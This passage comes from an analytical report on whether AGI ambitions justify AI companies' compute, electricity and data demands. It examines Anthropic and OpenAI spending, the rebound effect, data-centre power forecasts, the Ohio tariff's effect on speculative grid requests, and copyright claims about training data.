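All three spent more on research than on serving customers, which supports the builders' account of what they are doing. Research took the smallest share at Anthropic, the only one with large sales. The five leading developers held less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they all used 60 percent of theirs for research, as Anthropic did, their research took less than 30 percent of the world total. The laboratories inside Google and Meta may divide their compute quite differently.

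Anthropic's prospectus has newer figures. The company's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn reported that in the same six months it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, a ratio of four to one. Because the $9.7 billion exceeds the total compute and infrastructure expense, it is probably the whole research and development budget, including researchers' pay.

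Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, uses the smaller total and reports that less than a third of it went on serving customers. If the $2.4 billion was all for compute, it was 27 percent of the total, and the true ratio of research to serving customers was at most about 2.7 to one. The ratio would be lower if Anthropic counted the cost of serving free users as marketing, as companies sometimes do, because some of the remaining $6.5 billion would then not have been for research.

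The same caution applies to OpenAI's figures. According to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), the company spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing for all purposes, so at least $3 billion of the research budget must have paid for something other than cloud computing.

None of these figures separates a model's final training run from the experiments before it. A rough calculation suggests that the final run is a small part of the total. If GPT-6 Astra's roughly 100,000 GPUs ran for three months at $5 an hour each (the duration and price are illustrative), the run cost about $1.1 billion, or 2 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. A run with twice as many chips for twice as long would still have cost less than a tenth of that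 budget.

Even a record training run uses far less computing power than OpenAI buys. If AGI does need infrastructure on the present scale, it must be for the experiments before the final training run or for running the finished system. The amount of experimentation "needed" depends on how well researchers choose their experiments and how quickly they want an answer, so it is partly a choice about speed.

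Research is also getting harder to separate from inference. When an AI agent designs an experiment, as in the TasteVal tests, the computation is inference but the purpose is research. In November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If that is right, a growing share of inference will be used for research, and a simple split between the two will be less useful for estimating how much compute the pursuit of AGI takes.

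### The evidence that demand is real

Customers are paying for AI, and few companies have ever reached such high revenue so quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

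The companies had expected less demand. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, against an internal target of $10 billion. In December 2025 Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on renting servers by 2029, according to Long's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a Chinese summary of an analysis by The Information. The deals it had signed by September 2026 could cost almost three times as much, though over a longer period. The unexpected demand came from Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work. Such an agent may run for hours on one task, so a single customer can use far more computation than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions.

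About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. This is better evidence of demand than a count of subscribers or weekly users, because a business has little reason to keep paying by the token for something it doesn't find useful. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much, even after subtracting those who had left. By the end of September, about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months.

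Chip rental prices also suggest that there is demand for computing power. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, even though chips normally lose value as newer ones appear. A glut would have pushed rents down faster. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the increase. Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site.

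Anthropic was still paying for scarce capacity in the third quarter. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company bought about half of that quarter's compute under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. The table below combines the quarterly revenue and compute figures. The compute figures for the first two quarters are estimates based on the half-year total and the share of second-quarter revenue spent on compute.

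| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | 72 percent |
| Second | $11.6 billion | About $5.5 billion | 48 percent |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 percent |

Anthropic's revenue far outpaced its computing costs in the second quarter, and in the third it paid extra to add capacity, which suggests it was short of computing power. This doesn't prove that customers needed every chip, since Anthropic used most of its compute for research in the first half of the year. Demand for research can raise chip rents just as customer demand can, and a large part of the rent money may come from shareholders who expect the research to be profitable later.

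### The evidence that demand may fall short

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 percent. The slowdown may have become sharper during the quarter. You and Bye cite a report that Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. If July brought in that much, August and September averaged about $5.8 billion each, only 6 or 7 percent more. Companies calculate run rates in different ways, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that growth was barely exceptional by late summer.

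Nobody outside Anthropic knows why its growth slowed. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calls this the biggest open question about the company's finances. Mowshowitz suggests that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, that GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and that seasonal habits may have played a part. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. All of these would be problems for Anthropic, but they wouldn't show that people want less AI.

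Cheaper competition may also have contributed to the slowdown. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47, so they directly account for little of the slowdown. The $600 million doesn't include revenue lost from customers who left for a cheaper model, or who used one for simple tasks and kept Claude for difficult ones.

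PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers and that private credit pays for the difference. If so, those prices may not last, and part of today's use depends on lenders continuing to fund them. But Anthropic as a whole can't be selling below the cost of serving its customers, because its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion was nearly seven times its cost of revenue.

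OpenAI's trouble is more recent. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, nearly 20 percent below target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). That implies a target of about $62 billion. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It says its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter and its advertising business is growing fast.

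A missed target is weaker evidence of weak demand than a fall in sales, and $50 billion is still more than OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $40 billion in August. Some of the missing revenue may have gone to Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI in the second quarter. It matters little to a data centre's owner which of them pays the rent. A shift to cheap open models might not leave data centres empty either, because those models also need chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would lose revenue first, and data centres would suffer if those developers then couldn't honour their contracts.

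The shortfall is serious because the companies have ordered so far ahead. In August OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion. In December Brockman told staff to plan projects around six months instead of two years because "two years is an eternity in AI". Planning that way probably suits a software team, but it fits poorly with orders for computing capacity that depend on what customers will want in 2030.

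Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the year from October 2026. If compute stayed at 58 percent of revenue, it would need about $120 billion of revenue that year, about three-quarters more than the annualised $68 billion of the third quarter. That seems quite achievable given the growth of early 2026, but it would be close at the pace of August and September. Williams writes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars for the years after that.

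Rents and contracts also can't show how much the chips are used. A company may rent capacity early to keep it from a rival, or leave some idle until demand peaks. Outsiders would learn more if companies reported utilisation rates (the share of available computation that does useful work) separately for research and for customers.

### Why cheaper computation can increase total use

Even if better methods reduce the computation each task takes, total use may not fall. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because they made steam power worth using in many more places. Economists call this pattern the rebound effect.

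Suppose a task takes an amount of computation c, and its price falls in proportion as c falls. Suppose also that the number of tasks customers buy is proportional to c^(−ε), where ε, the price elasticity of demand, measures how strongly they respond to price. Total computation is the amount per task multiplied by the number of tasks, so it is proportional to

c × c^(−ε) = c^(1−ε).

If ε is 0.5, halving the computation per task raises the number of tasks by 41 percent. This rebound cancels part of the saving, so total use falls by 29 percent instead of 50. If ε is 1, total use stays the same. If ε is 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as many tasks, and total use rises by 41 percent. Whether better methods reduce or increase the use of data centres therefore depends on whether ε is below or above 1.

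People in the industry often assume that ε is well above 1, and they may be right. When a coding agent becomes cheap enough, a company can have it test every change to its software instead of only the important ones. But growth in use after a price cut doesn't measure ε, because AI models have been getting better as well as cheaper. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter came to only a few percent of its revenue, yet its sales before subtracting them rose by about half. Most of that increase must have come from new customers, new uses or better products. To measure ε, researchers would need to see how use changes when a model's price falls but its quality stays the same. Even then, the result would apply only to the prices they observed, since customers may eventually run out of tasks worth paying for.

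The rebound effect helps to explain how builders and efficiency researchers can both be right. A method that halves the compute needed to reach AGI could also double sales of AI services, so the company that discovered the method would want more data centres. Its order for new capacity would then be evidence of good business, even though AGI required less compute than before.

### Selling more and reaching AGI

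The commercial need for compute depends on its price. If rental prices doubled, some customers would send fewer requests or switch to a smaller model, and a smaller build-out would be enough. The minimum compute needed to build AGI depends on the methods available, not on what customers will pay.

Customers and researchers also compete for the same chips. If a company had a fixed supply and cared only about reaching AGI, it could limit its customers' use and give the capacity to its researchers. OpenAI recently told its staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, although it says it will keep investing in frontier reasoning models.

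Builders can make a strong case that customers pay for the research. In their view, a company that turned customers away would soon run out of money for experiments, so the data centres that serve them are financially necessary even if not technically necessary. Anthropic's accounts partly support this. Its third-quarter sales of $17 billion more than covered the $9.9 billion it spent on all computing, including research.

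But those accounts also suggest that a developer can earn the money with relatively little hardware. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of serving its customers was only about 2.4 times as high. The difference between revenue and cost pays for research, and it depends on prices and efficiency as much as on gigawatts. OpenAI is in a harder position because it wants to add to its 1.2 billion weekly users, and those who don't pay use capacity without helping to fund research unless they bring in advertising revenue.

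Data centres can also change purpose after they open. The owner of Colossus 1 had its own frontier models to train, but in 2026 it rented the data centre to a competitor. The reason a developer gives when proposing a site is therefore a poor guide to how the chips will be used a few years later.

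## How is AGI used to argue for electricity and public support, and is the need real?

Investors can fund a data centre, but its owner also needs permits, land and usually a grid connection. AI companies therefore also make their case to officials, who care more about national strength, jobs and electricity bills than about share prices. The companies rely on AGI less in these arguments than one might expect.

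### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office asking for a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year. His main reason was an "electron gap" with China, which added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW. The three-page covering letter mentions AGI only in a sentence about OpenAI's mission. The letter's stated goals are to keep the American lead in AI and to rebuild industry.

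This is a claim about being first, and the comparison with China gives it only weak support. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind power, which on average produces far less than its rated output, and that capacity serves a whole economy. Lehane's letter also opens by saying that the United States leads the world in AI, so China's eightfold advantage in new capacity had not yet put it ahead. He could reply that the shortage will matter later, once American companies have more chips than they can power. But his target also covered ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old power plants, so it doesn't estimate what AI needs, let alone AGI.

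OpenAI has used the comparison with several audiences. It made the comparison a month earlier in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), and told the public in *Seizing the AI opportunity* that "electrons are the new oil". In a submission on science policy, OpenAI said that compute now plays the role in discovery that particle accelerators and telescopes once did, much as Sutskever had argued in 2017.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) comes much closer to a complete necessity claim. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. If a handful of American companies did the same, frontier training would need 20 to 25 GW. Anthropic estimated that the whole American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, because many experts expected inference to need at least as much power as training.

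Anthropic supported the 50 GW figure with other people's forecasts, including one of 117 GW for AI worldwide in 2028. The United States accounted for almost half of the world's data centre power use, so Anthropic concluded that the country needed to be ready to run at least 50 GW to keep pace. The figure combines a forecast of what the industry will buy with a decision to keep America's share of it. If every country built half as much, the same reasoning would give about 25 GW for the United States.

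The training figures are easier to check. GPT-6 Astra's training run in 2026 probably drew about 0.2 GW, so the largest run would have to grow about tenfold in a year to reach the 2 GW that Anthropic forecast for 2027. That forecast looks high, although another developer may already have used a bigger site. Anthropic has since become less specific. Its *Covering electricity price increases* says that a frontier model will "soon require gigawatts of power" and that the country will need the 50 GW "over the next several years", rather than by 2028.

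Another argument is that advanced AI will make up for the harm it does to the climate. Altman listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs in *The Intelligence Age*, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, found that the use of AI to cut emissions is lagging behind AI's own energy use. One reason is that less than half of the world's energy demand is in places with policies to promote AI in the energy sector.

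That finding is about present tools, so it doesn't refute a claim about AGI. But a gas plant built for a data centre emits as soon as it runs, whereas the savings depend on AGI arriving and finding something useful, and on governments and companies adopting what it finds. The IEA found that adoption is slow, and a more intelligent system wouldn't necessarily speed it up.

### What governments granted

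The US government agreed to much of this. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites. In October the department asked the federal energy regulator to write standard rules for connecting very large customers to the grid, which Lehane welcomed. In April 2026 Trump announced a 10 GW data centre at Piketon, in southern Ohio, that his administration called the world's largest. The head of the utility American Electric Power (AEP) cited it as an example of the projects behind the company's five-year, $78 billion capital plan, according to the Ohio radio station WYSU (2026).

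Most states also offer tax breaks. Texas gave up $157 million through its sales tax exemption in 2023 and expected to give up $1 billion in 2025, according to London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). In 2024 Georgia's legislature voted to suspend the state's tax breaks for two years, but the governor vetoed the bill.

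Days after Lehane's letter, Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop", meaning a loan guarantee, could make AI chips cheaper to finance. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar withdrew the word, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

Critics pointed to the letter, in which Lehane had asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees". He wanted them for manufacturers of products such as transformers and electrical steel, so Altman's denial is consistent with the letter. But Lehane also asked for AI data centres to be covered by an existing manufacturing tax credit, worth 35 percent of eligible investment. If everything in a 1 GW campus costing $41 billion qualified, taxpayers would contribute about $14 billion. They would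 bear that cost even if the data centre succeeded, whereas a loan guarantee costs them money only if the borrower fails to repay.

People who live near the sites have been harder to persuade. London Economics International reported in 2025 that residents had delayed or stopped many projects over noise, water and electricity rates. By August 2026 the Climate Leadership Council's *Alarm check* (2026) was describing a backlash from policymakers and the public, although it argued that AI was only part of the reason for rising electricity demand. Data & Society's *Myths of AI* (2026) disputes the idea that data centres are the future of American prosperity. Even if AGI required a 5 GW site, that wouldn't mean a particular town should host it. This may be why companies talk to towns about jobs and tax revenue, and why Anthropic has promised to cover the electricity price increases its data centres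 cause.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Some forecasts give power in gigawatts (GW), and others give the energy used over a year in terawatt-hours (TWh). A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

The latest official American projection comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, and will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that worldwide use will grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The research firm BloombergNEF has also forecast American demand (covered in Walton's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, 2026) and world demand (*Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate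 Challenges*, 2026).

| Forecaster | Area and year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | United States, 2030 | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) |
| EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, 2026 | United States, 2030 | About 390 to 800 TWh |
| IEA, early 2025 | United States, 2030 | About 430 TWh |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | United States, 2030 | About 118 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | World, 2030 | 950 TWh |
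| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | World, 2035 | 2,354 TWh |

The two official projections don't fit together well. The American figure of 649 TWh is 68 percent of the IEA's world total, yet the United States now accounts for less than half of the world's data centre electricity. Either its share is about to rise steeply or at least one of the projections is wrong. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between their American figure and the IEA's mainly to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship.

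Forecasters calculate electricity use by multiplying the number of machines by the power each one draws, then adding cooling and other overheads. Small changes in the assumptions can change the total substantially. If servers doing inference run at 30 percent of their capacity instead of 20, and draw more power when idle, the total for 2030 rises to 782 TWh with the same machines. If AI chips last four years instead of five, it falls to 590 TWh. Chip orders are known only six months to two years ahead. Market researchers have recently cut their forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their forecasts of revenue, because they expect fewer but more powerful chips.

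A company may quote twice as much power as a critic for the same data centres if the company counts the capacity they reserve and the critic counts their average use. Using 649 TWh in a year means drawing 74 GW on average. But data centres use only about half of the connection they reserve, so Smith and colleagues put the capacity they would need at 148 GW.

The Berkeley range also leaves out technological breakthroughs and sharp changes in the market. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* allows for some of this by adding three cases to its main projection, covering faster adoption of AI, greater efficiency and tighter bottlenecks. Like Van Nieuwerburgh, all these forecasters predict what companies will install, not what AGI needs, so a company that cites their figures as evidence of need is relying on its own industry's buying plans.

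In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey warns regulators about a "common tendency to overestimate" the electricity used by information technology. The best-known example is a 1999 forecast for the internet. Actual data centre electricity use in 2024 was at the low end of the Berkeley laboratory's earlier range. But world data centre demand grew by 17 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports a forecast of 194 GW, 83 percent higher than the same firm's figure seven months before. A forecast that can nearly double in seven months is a poor basis for building a power plant meant to last 30 years, even if the new figure is right.

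### Requests for data centres that may never exist

Utilities plan mostly from the connection requests they receive, and many of these are speculative, meaning that the project may never be built or that the developer has also proposed it elsewhere. A data centre takes two or three years to design and build, but new power lines and plants often take longer, so developers apply early for several sites and choose one later. London Economics International quotes a former Texas utility commissioner who explained that developers will keep buying places in the queue as long as a place costs less than the option to use it is worth.

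If a developer applies to five utilities for one 1 GW site and each counts the request in full, the national forecast rises by 5 GW. Utilities increasingly discount early requests, but they have little experience in judging how large the discount should be. Environmental and consumer groups told federal regulators that PJM, which runs the largest American regional grid, couldn't check whether two of its utilities were counting the same project. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres under construction. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

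Utilities also have a reason not to scrutinize high forecasts of electricity demand too closely. Regulators let many of them charge customers for approved investments plus a profit, so a higher forecast can increase their profit by justifying more building.

#### What happened when Ohio asked for money

The best evidence of how many requests are serious comes from AEP Ohio, part of the AEP group, which stopped accepting new data centres in 2023 because it couldn't keep up with applications. E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* reports that 50 customers wanted 30 GW. AEP put the recent peak demand of its existing Ohio customers at 8 to 10.5 GW (WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*).

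In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission ordered a special tariff for data centres (PUCO, 2025). A customer that wants more than 25 megawatts must sign a 12-year contract. After a four-year ramp-up, it pays for at least 85 percent of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less. If it leaves early, it owes three years of payments. Unless its credit is very good, it must also put up collateral worth half of its minimum charges.

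New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* describes how the requests shrank in two steps. Developers asked for 13.0 GW at 36 sites once they had to pay for an engineering study, then signed for 5.6 GW when AEP Ohio offered them contracts. The signed amount is less than a fifth of the original 30 GW, which matches the ratio given by the former Google director.

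AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, or "tire kickers". The Buckeye Institute, a free-market research group, warns in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff's terms will drive real projects to other states. That warning may have some merit. AEP's contracted new demand across all its states doubled to 56 GW while its Ohio queue was shrinking, and Texas accounted for 36 GW of that total, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). Nobody has published a comparison of the Ohio queue and the contracted projects that would show how many moved.

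Ohio's manufacturers, who also pay for electricity, made the opposite complaint, telling regulators that the 13 GW figure was still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central. But AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12.2 GW of data centres before the tariff began, which brings its total to 17.9 GW, well above its existing peak. So the original queue greatly exaggerated demand, but the demand that remained was still very large.

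Utilities sometimes plan for less demand than the total in their queues. AEP told PJM that it had narrowed about 35 GW of requests in Ohio to those from customers who controlled a site and were ready to sign. It then counted only 60 percent of those customers' demand, the minimum they would have had to pay for under the rules at the time. A company or politician who quotes the raw total as evidence of need ignores these deductions.

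### Are there enough chips to use the power?

London Economics International tested the forecasts themselves, in a study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. Data centres need chips as well as electricity, so if American forecasts imply more chips than the world can make, some of the data centres can't be built. The consultancy worked backwards in four steps:

1. It added up forecasts from utilities and grid operators covering 77 percent of the American power system, choosing the low figure where there was a range. Data centre demand rose from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of about 57 GW.
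2. It estimated that each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, would draw about 1.5 kilowatts in 2025 and 1.75 in 2030.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gave 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. It took world shipments of 3.85 million chips in 2023 and assumed that production would grow by an average of 10.7 percent a year, to 7.9 million in 2030. Six years of this output could use 63 GW.

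Meeting the American forecasts would therefore have required about 90 percent of the world's chip supply, when the United States was buying less than half. London Economics International concluded that the forecasts were too high.

The arithmetic is right, but the fourth step is out of date. The shipment data that Smith and colleagues used for their American model include just over 7 million AI chips in 2024 alone, and 19 million in 2030. Unlike the earlier study, these figures include custom chips designed by companies such as Google.

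Power is a better basis for comparison than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW. If half of them were sold in 2025, which is plausible because the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, the chips supplied in 2025 would need about 15 GW. That is twice the 7.6 GW implied by the London Economics assumptions. Without growth, six years of supply at that rate would amount to 90 GW of chips, and the American forecasts would account for 63 percent of it. If supply grew by 20 percent a year, they would account for 38 percent.

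The London Economics International study no longer shows that the 2025 forecasts were impossible. BloombergNEF also bases its forecast on chips, and its figure of 118 GW for 2030 is far above the 65 GW that London Economics International judged not credible, even after allowing for the parts of the country its study left out. The test is still useful, and anyone can apply it to a new forecast if the chip figures are up to date.

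### How much new demand fits on the existing grid?

Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, usually in extreme heat or cold, and much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) asked how much new demand the existing system could serve if the new customers used less power during those hours.

Let D(t) be existing demand in hour t, P the peak that planners are prepared to serve, and X the new demand, which is constant. In any hour when D(t) + X is greater than P, the new customers must give up the difference. The share of their annual electricity that they lose is

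r = Σ max(0, D(t) + X − P) / (8,760 × X).

For each region, the researchers set a limit on r, the share of its annual electricity that the new load would give up, and looked for the largest new load, X, that stayed within that limit. They used a separate peak for each season. For example, a grid prepared to serve 100 GW might gain 10 GW of data centres. If existing demand exceeds 90 GW in only 50 hours a year, and averages 95 GW in those hours, the data centres must give up an average of 5 GW for 50 hours. That is 250 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.3 percent of the 87,600 they would use running at full power all year.

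Norris and colleagues did this for 22 regions that together serve 95 percent of the country's peak demand:

| Share of annual use given up | New demand that fits | Average length of each cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 percent | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5 percent | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1 percent | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

A quarter of one percent equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. In practice the cuts would be spread over more hours, and the data centres could keep at least half of their power in nearly 90 percent of those hours. The Berkeley projection implies that average data centre demand will grow by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030, so on paper even the strictest limit leaves enough room for that growth.

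The calculation leaves out how quickly power plants can start and stop. It also leaves out transmission lines, which may be too weak to deliver the power where developers want it. At the 0.5 percent limit, only 18 GW of the room for new demand is in PJM's region, and data centres tend to cluster. Norris and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that the country needs no new plants or lines. Running existing plants for more hours would also burn more fuel.

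Still, this is good evidence that a gigawatt of data centres doesn't automatically require a gigawatt of new power plants. Data centres can draw less from the grid by using their own generators, moving work elsewhere or pausing it. Builders accept this too. Lehane wrote that OpenAI designs its data centres to be able to reduce their demand, and asked for faster connections for customers who agree to do so. If many customers agreed, the country could wait longer before deciding how many new plants to build.

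### What if the power comes too late?

Builders reply that the shortage is already here. In a podcast interview released around the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips in storage that it couldn't plug in, because it lacked finished buildings close to power. His remark is good evidence that a shortage of power and buildings can hold up a company that has already bought its chips, but we can learn little about AGI from it, since Microsoft also needs chips for its ordinary cloud customers.

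Training runs are likely to get much bigger as well. In August 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that the largest would draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028, well below Anthropic's 5 GW for that year, and more than 4 GW in 2030. If Astra's run drew 0.2 GW in 2026 and the requirement doubled every year, it would reach 0.8 GW in 2028 and 3.2 GW in 2030. Five companies with a 4 GW site each would need 20 GW, a small part of the 118 to 148 GW forecast for all American data centres in 2030.

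The builders' best argument is that delay is expensive. The chips for 1 GW cost about $28 billion, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. If they last five years, each year they spend in storage wastes about $5.6 billion. A new gas plant of the same size costs about $2.4 billion, based on a price the head of a large power company gave in 2025, so an unused plant would waste less money than a year of unused chips.

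Let o be the cost of a gigawatt that nobody uses and u the cost of a gigawatt that is missing when somebody needs it. If p is the probability that somebody will need it, building is worthwhile when pu > (1 − p)o, which means

p > o / (o + u).

With o at $2.4 billion and u at $5.6 billion, a company should want the plant built if it sees at least a 30 percent chance of needing it. It can therefore sensibly and honestly ask for more power than it expects to use. If other customers would pay three-quarters of the cost of an unused plant, the company's own o falls to $0.6 billion, and a chance of about 10 percent is enough. The amount a company asks for therefore depends on who bears the risk as well as on what it needs.

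### One giant site or several smaller ones?

A single 5 GW site is much harder to supply than ten sites of 0.5 GW. Anthropic used the need for very large, concentrated supplies to argue for federal land, faster transmission lines and, if national security required it, orders forcing utilities to connect a site. It expected 20 to 25 GW to be "split across several locations", but that total was for several companies, each with its own large site.

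Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, but a developer can still split the run across sites by giving each site a complete copy of the model and different data to learn from, then combining the changes at intervals. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A link that carries one terabit a second needs 16 seconds to send it. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, they spend more time waiting than computing. If they exchange results every 500 steps, waiting adds only about 0.3 percent to the computing time.

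Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind cut the communication between groups of chips about 500-fold with no loss of quality, although their models were tiny by frontier standards. It is less certain that communicating less often works as well for the largest models. Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across data centres, because much of it is running many separate copies of a model.

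Splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce its total electricity use, and may increase it a little, but it weakens the case for giving one enormous site exceptional treatment. A company could use spare capacity in several of the regions that Norris and colleagues studied, and slow one site during a heatwave while the others continued. The case for a single site is even weaker for inference, which Anthropic itself says is well suited to a wide network of smaller data centres.

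### Who pays if the forecast is wrong?

A utility that builds for a data centre usually recovers the cost over decades. London Economics International puts the life of a data centre at about 15 years, compared with 30 to 40 for a gas plant and 30 for a power line. If the data centre never arrives or leaves early, regulators generally let the utility collect the remaining cost from its other customers, as long as the investment looked prudent when it was made. Where independent companies own the power plants, as in Ohio, their shareholders bear more of this risk.

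Other customers can pay more even if no data centre is built. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available for the peak demand it forecasts, so a higher forecast can raise these payments. This is why Ohio's manufacturers objected to a few gigawatts of forecast demand. In August 2026 the state's regulator ordered AEP Ohio to protect other customers from data centres' effects on energy prices as well, according to PUCO (2026).

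If a forecast is too low, the utility must make new customers wait, and the region may lose investment. Large customers who arrive and stay can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. The case for building early is therefore strongest where the data centre's owner has agreed to pay even if its plans change. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) recommends such agreements.

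Ohio's tariff partly achieves this. A customer that leaves after five years at full capacity owes three more years of minimum payments, so it will have covered about eight years of a power line that lasts 30. Someone else has to pay for the other 22 unless a new customer takes over the connection. Anthropic has promised to cover the price increases its data centres cause for consumers, but when a tighter market raises everybody's prices, somebody has to estimate how much of the increase those data centres caused.

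Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the Ohio settlement and proposed an alternative that would have shifted more of the cost to households, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers. The companies may simply have wanted better terms, as any large customer would. But the freedom to leave is worth most to a company that isn't sure it will need the power for 12 years, because a company that is certain gives up little by promising to pay for it.

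## How is AGI used to argue for access to data, and is the data needed?

A training run also needs text, and most text belongs to somebody. A company that asks for chips or electricity expects someone to pay the supplier, but when AI companies ask for data, they usually ask governments to confirm that they may use other people's writing without paying for it.

### What OpenAI told two governments

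OpenAI made the claim most plainly in written evidence to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament. In the evidence, which became public in January 2024, OpenAI said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content*, OpenAI added that training only on public domain books and drawings more than a century old "might yield an interesting experiment".

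Taken literally, the claim is nearly true, because copyright covers even Wikipedia and most open-source software. But anyone may reuse those works under their licences, so the claim does little to show that developers need to use work without permission. A developer can use openly licensed text, pay for a licence or buy copies, without taking everything or being limited to century-old books. OpenAI was referring to "today's leading AI models", not AGI, so its claim can at least be tested.

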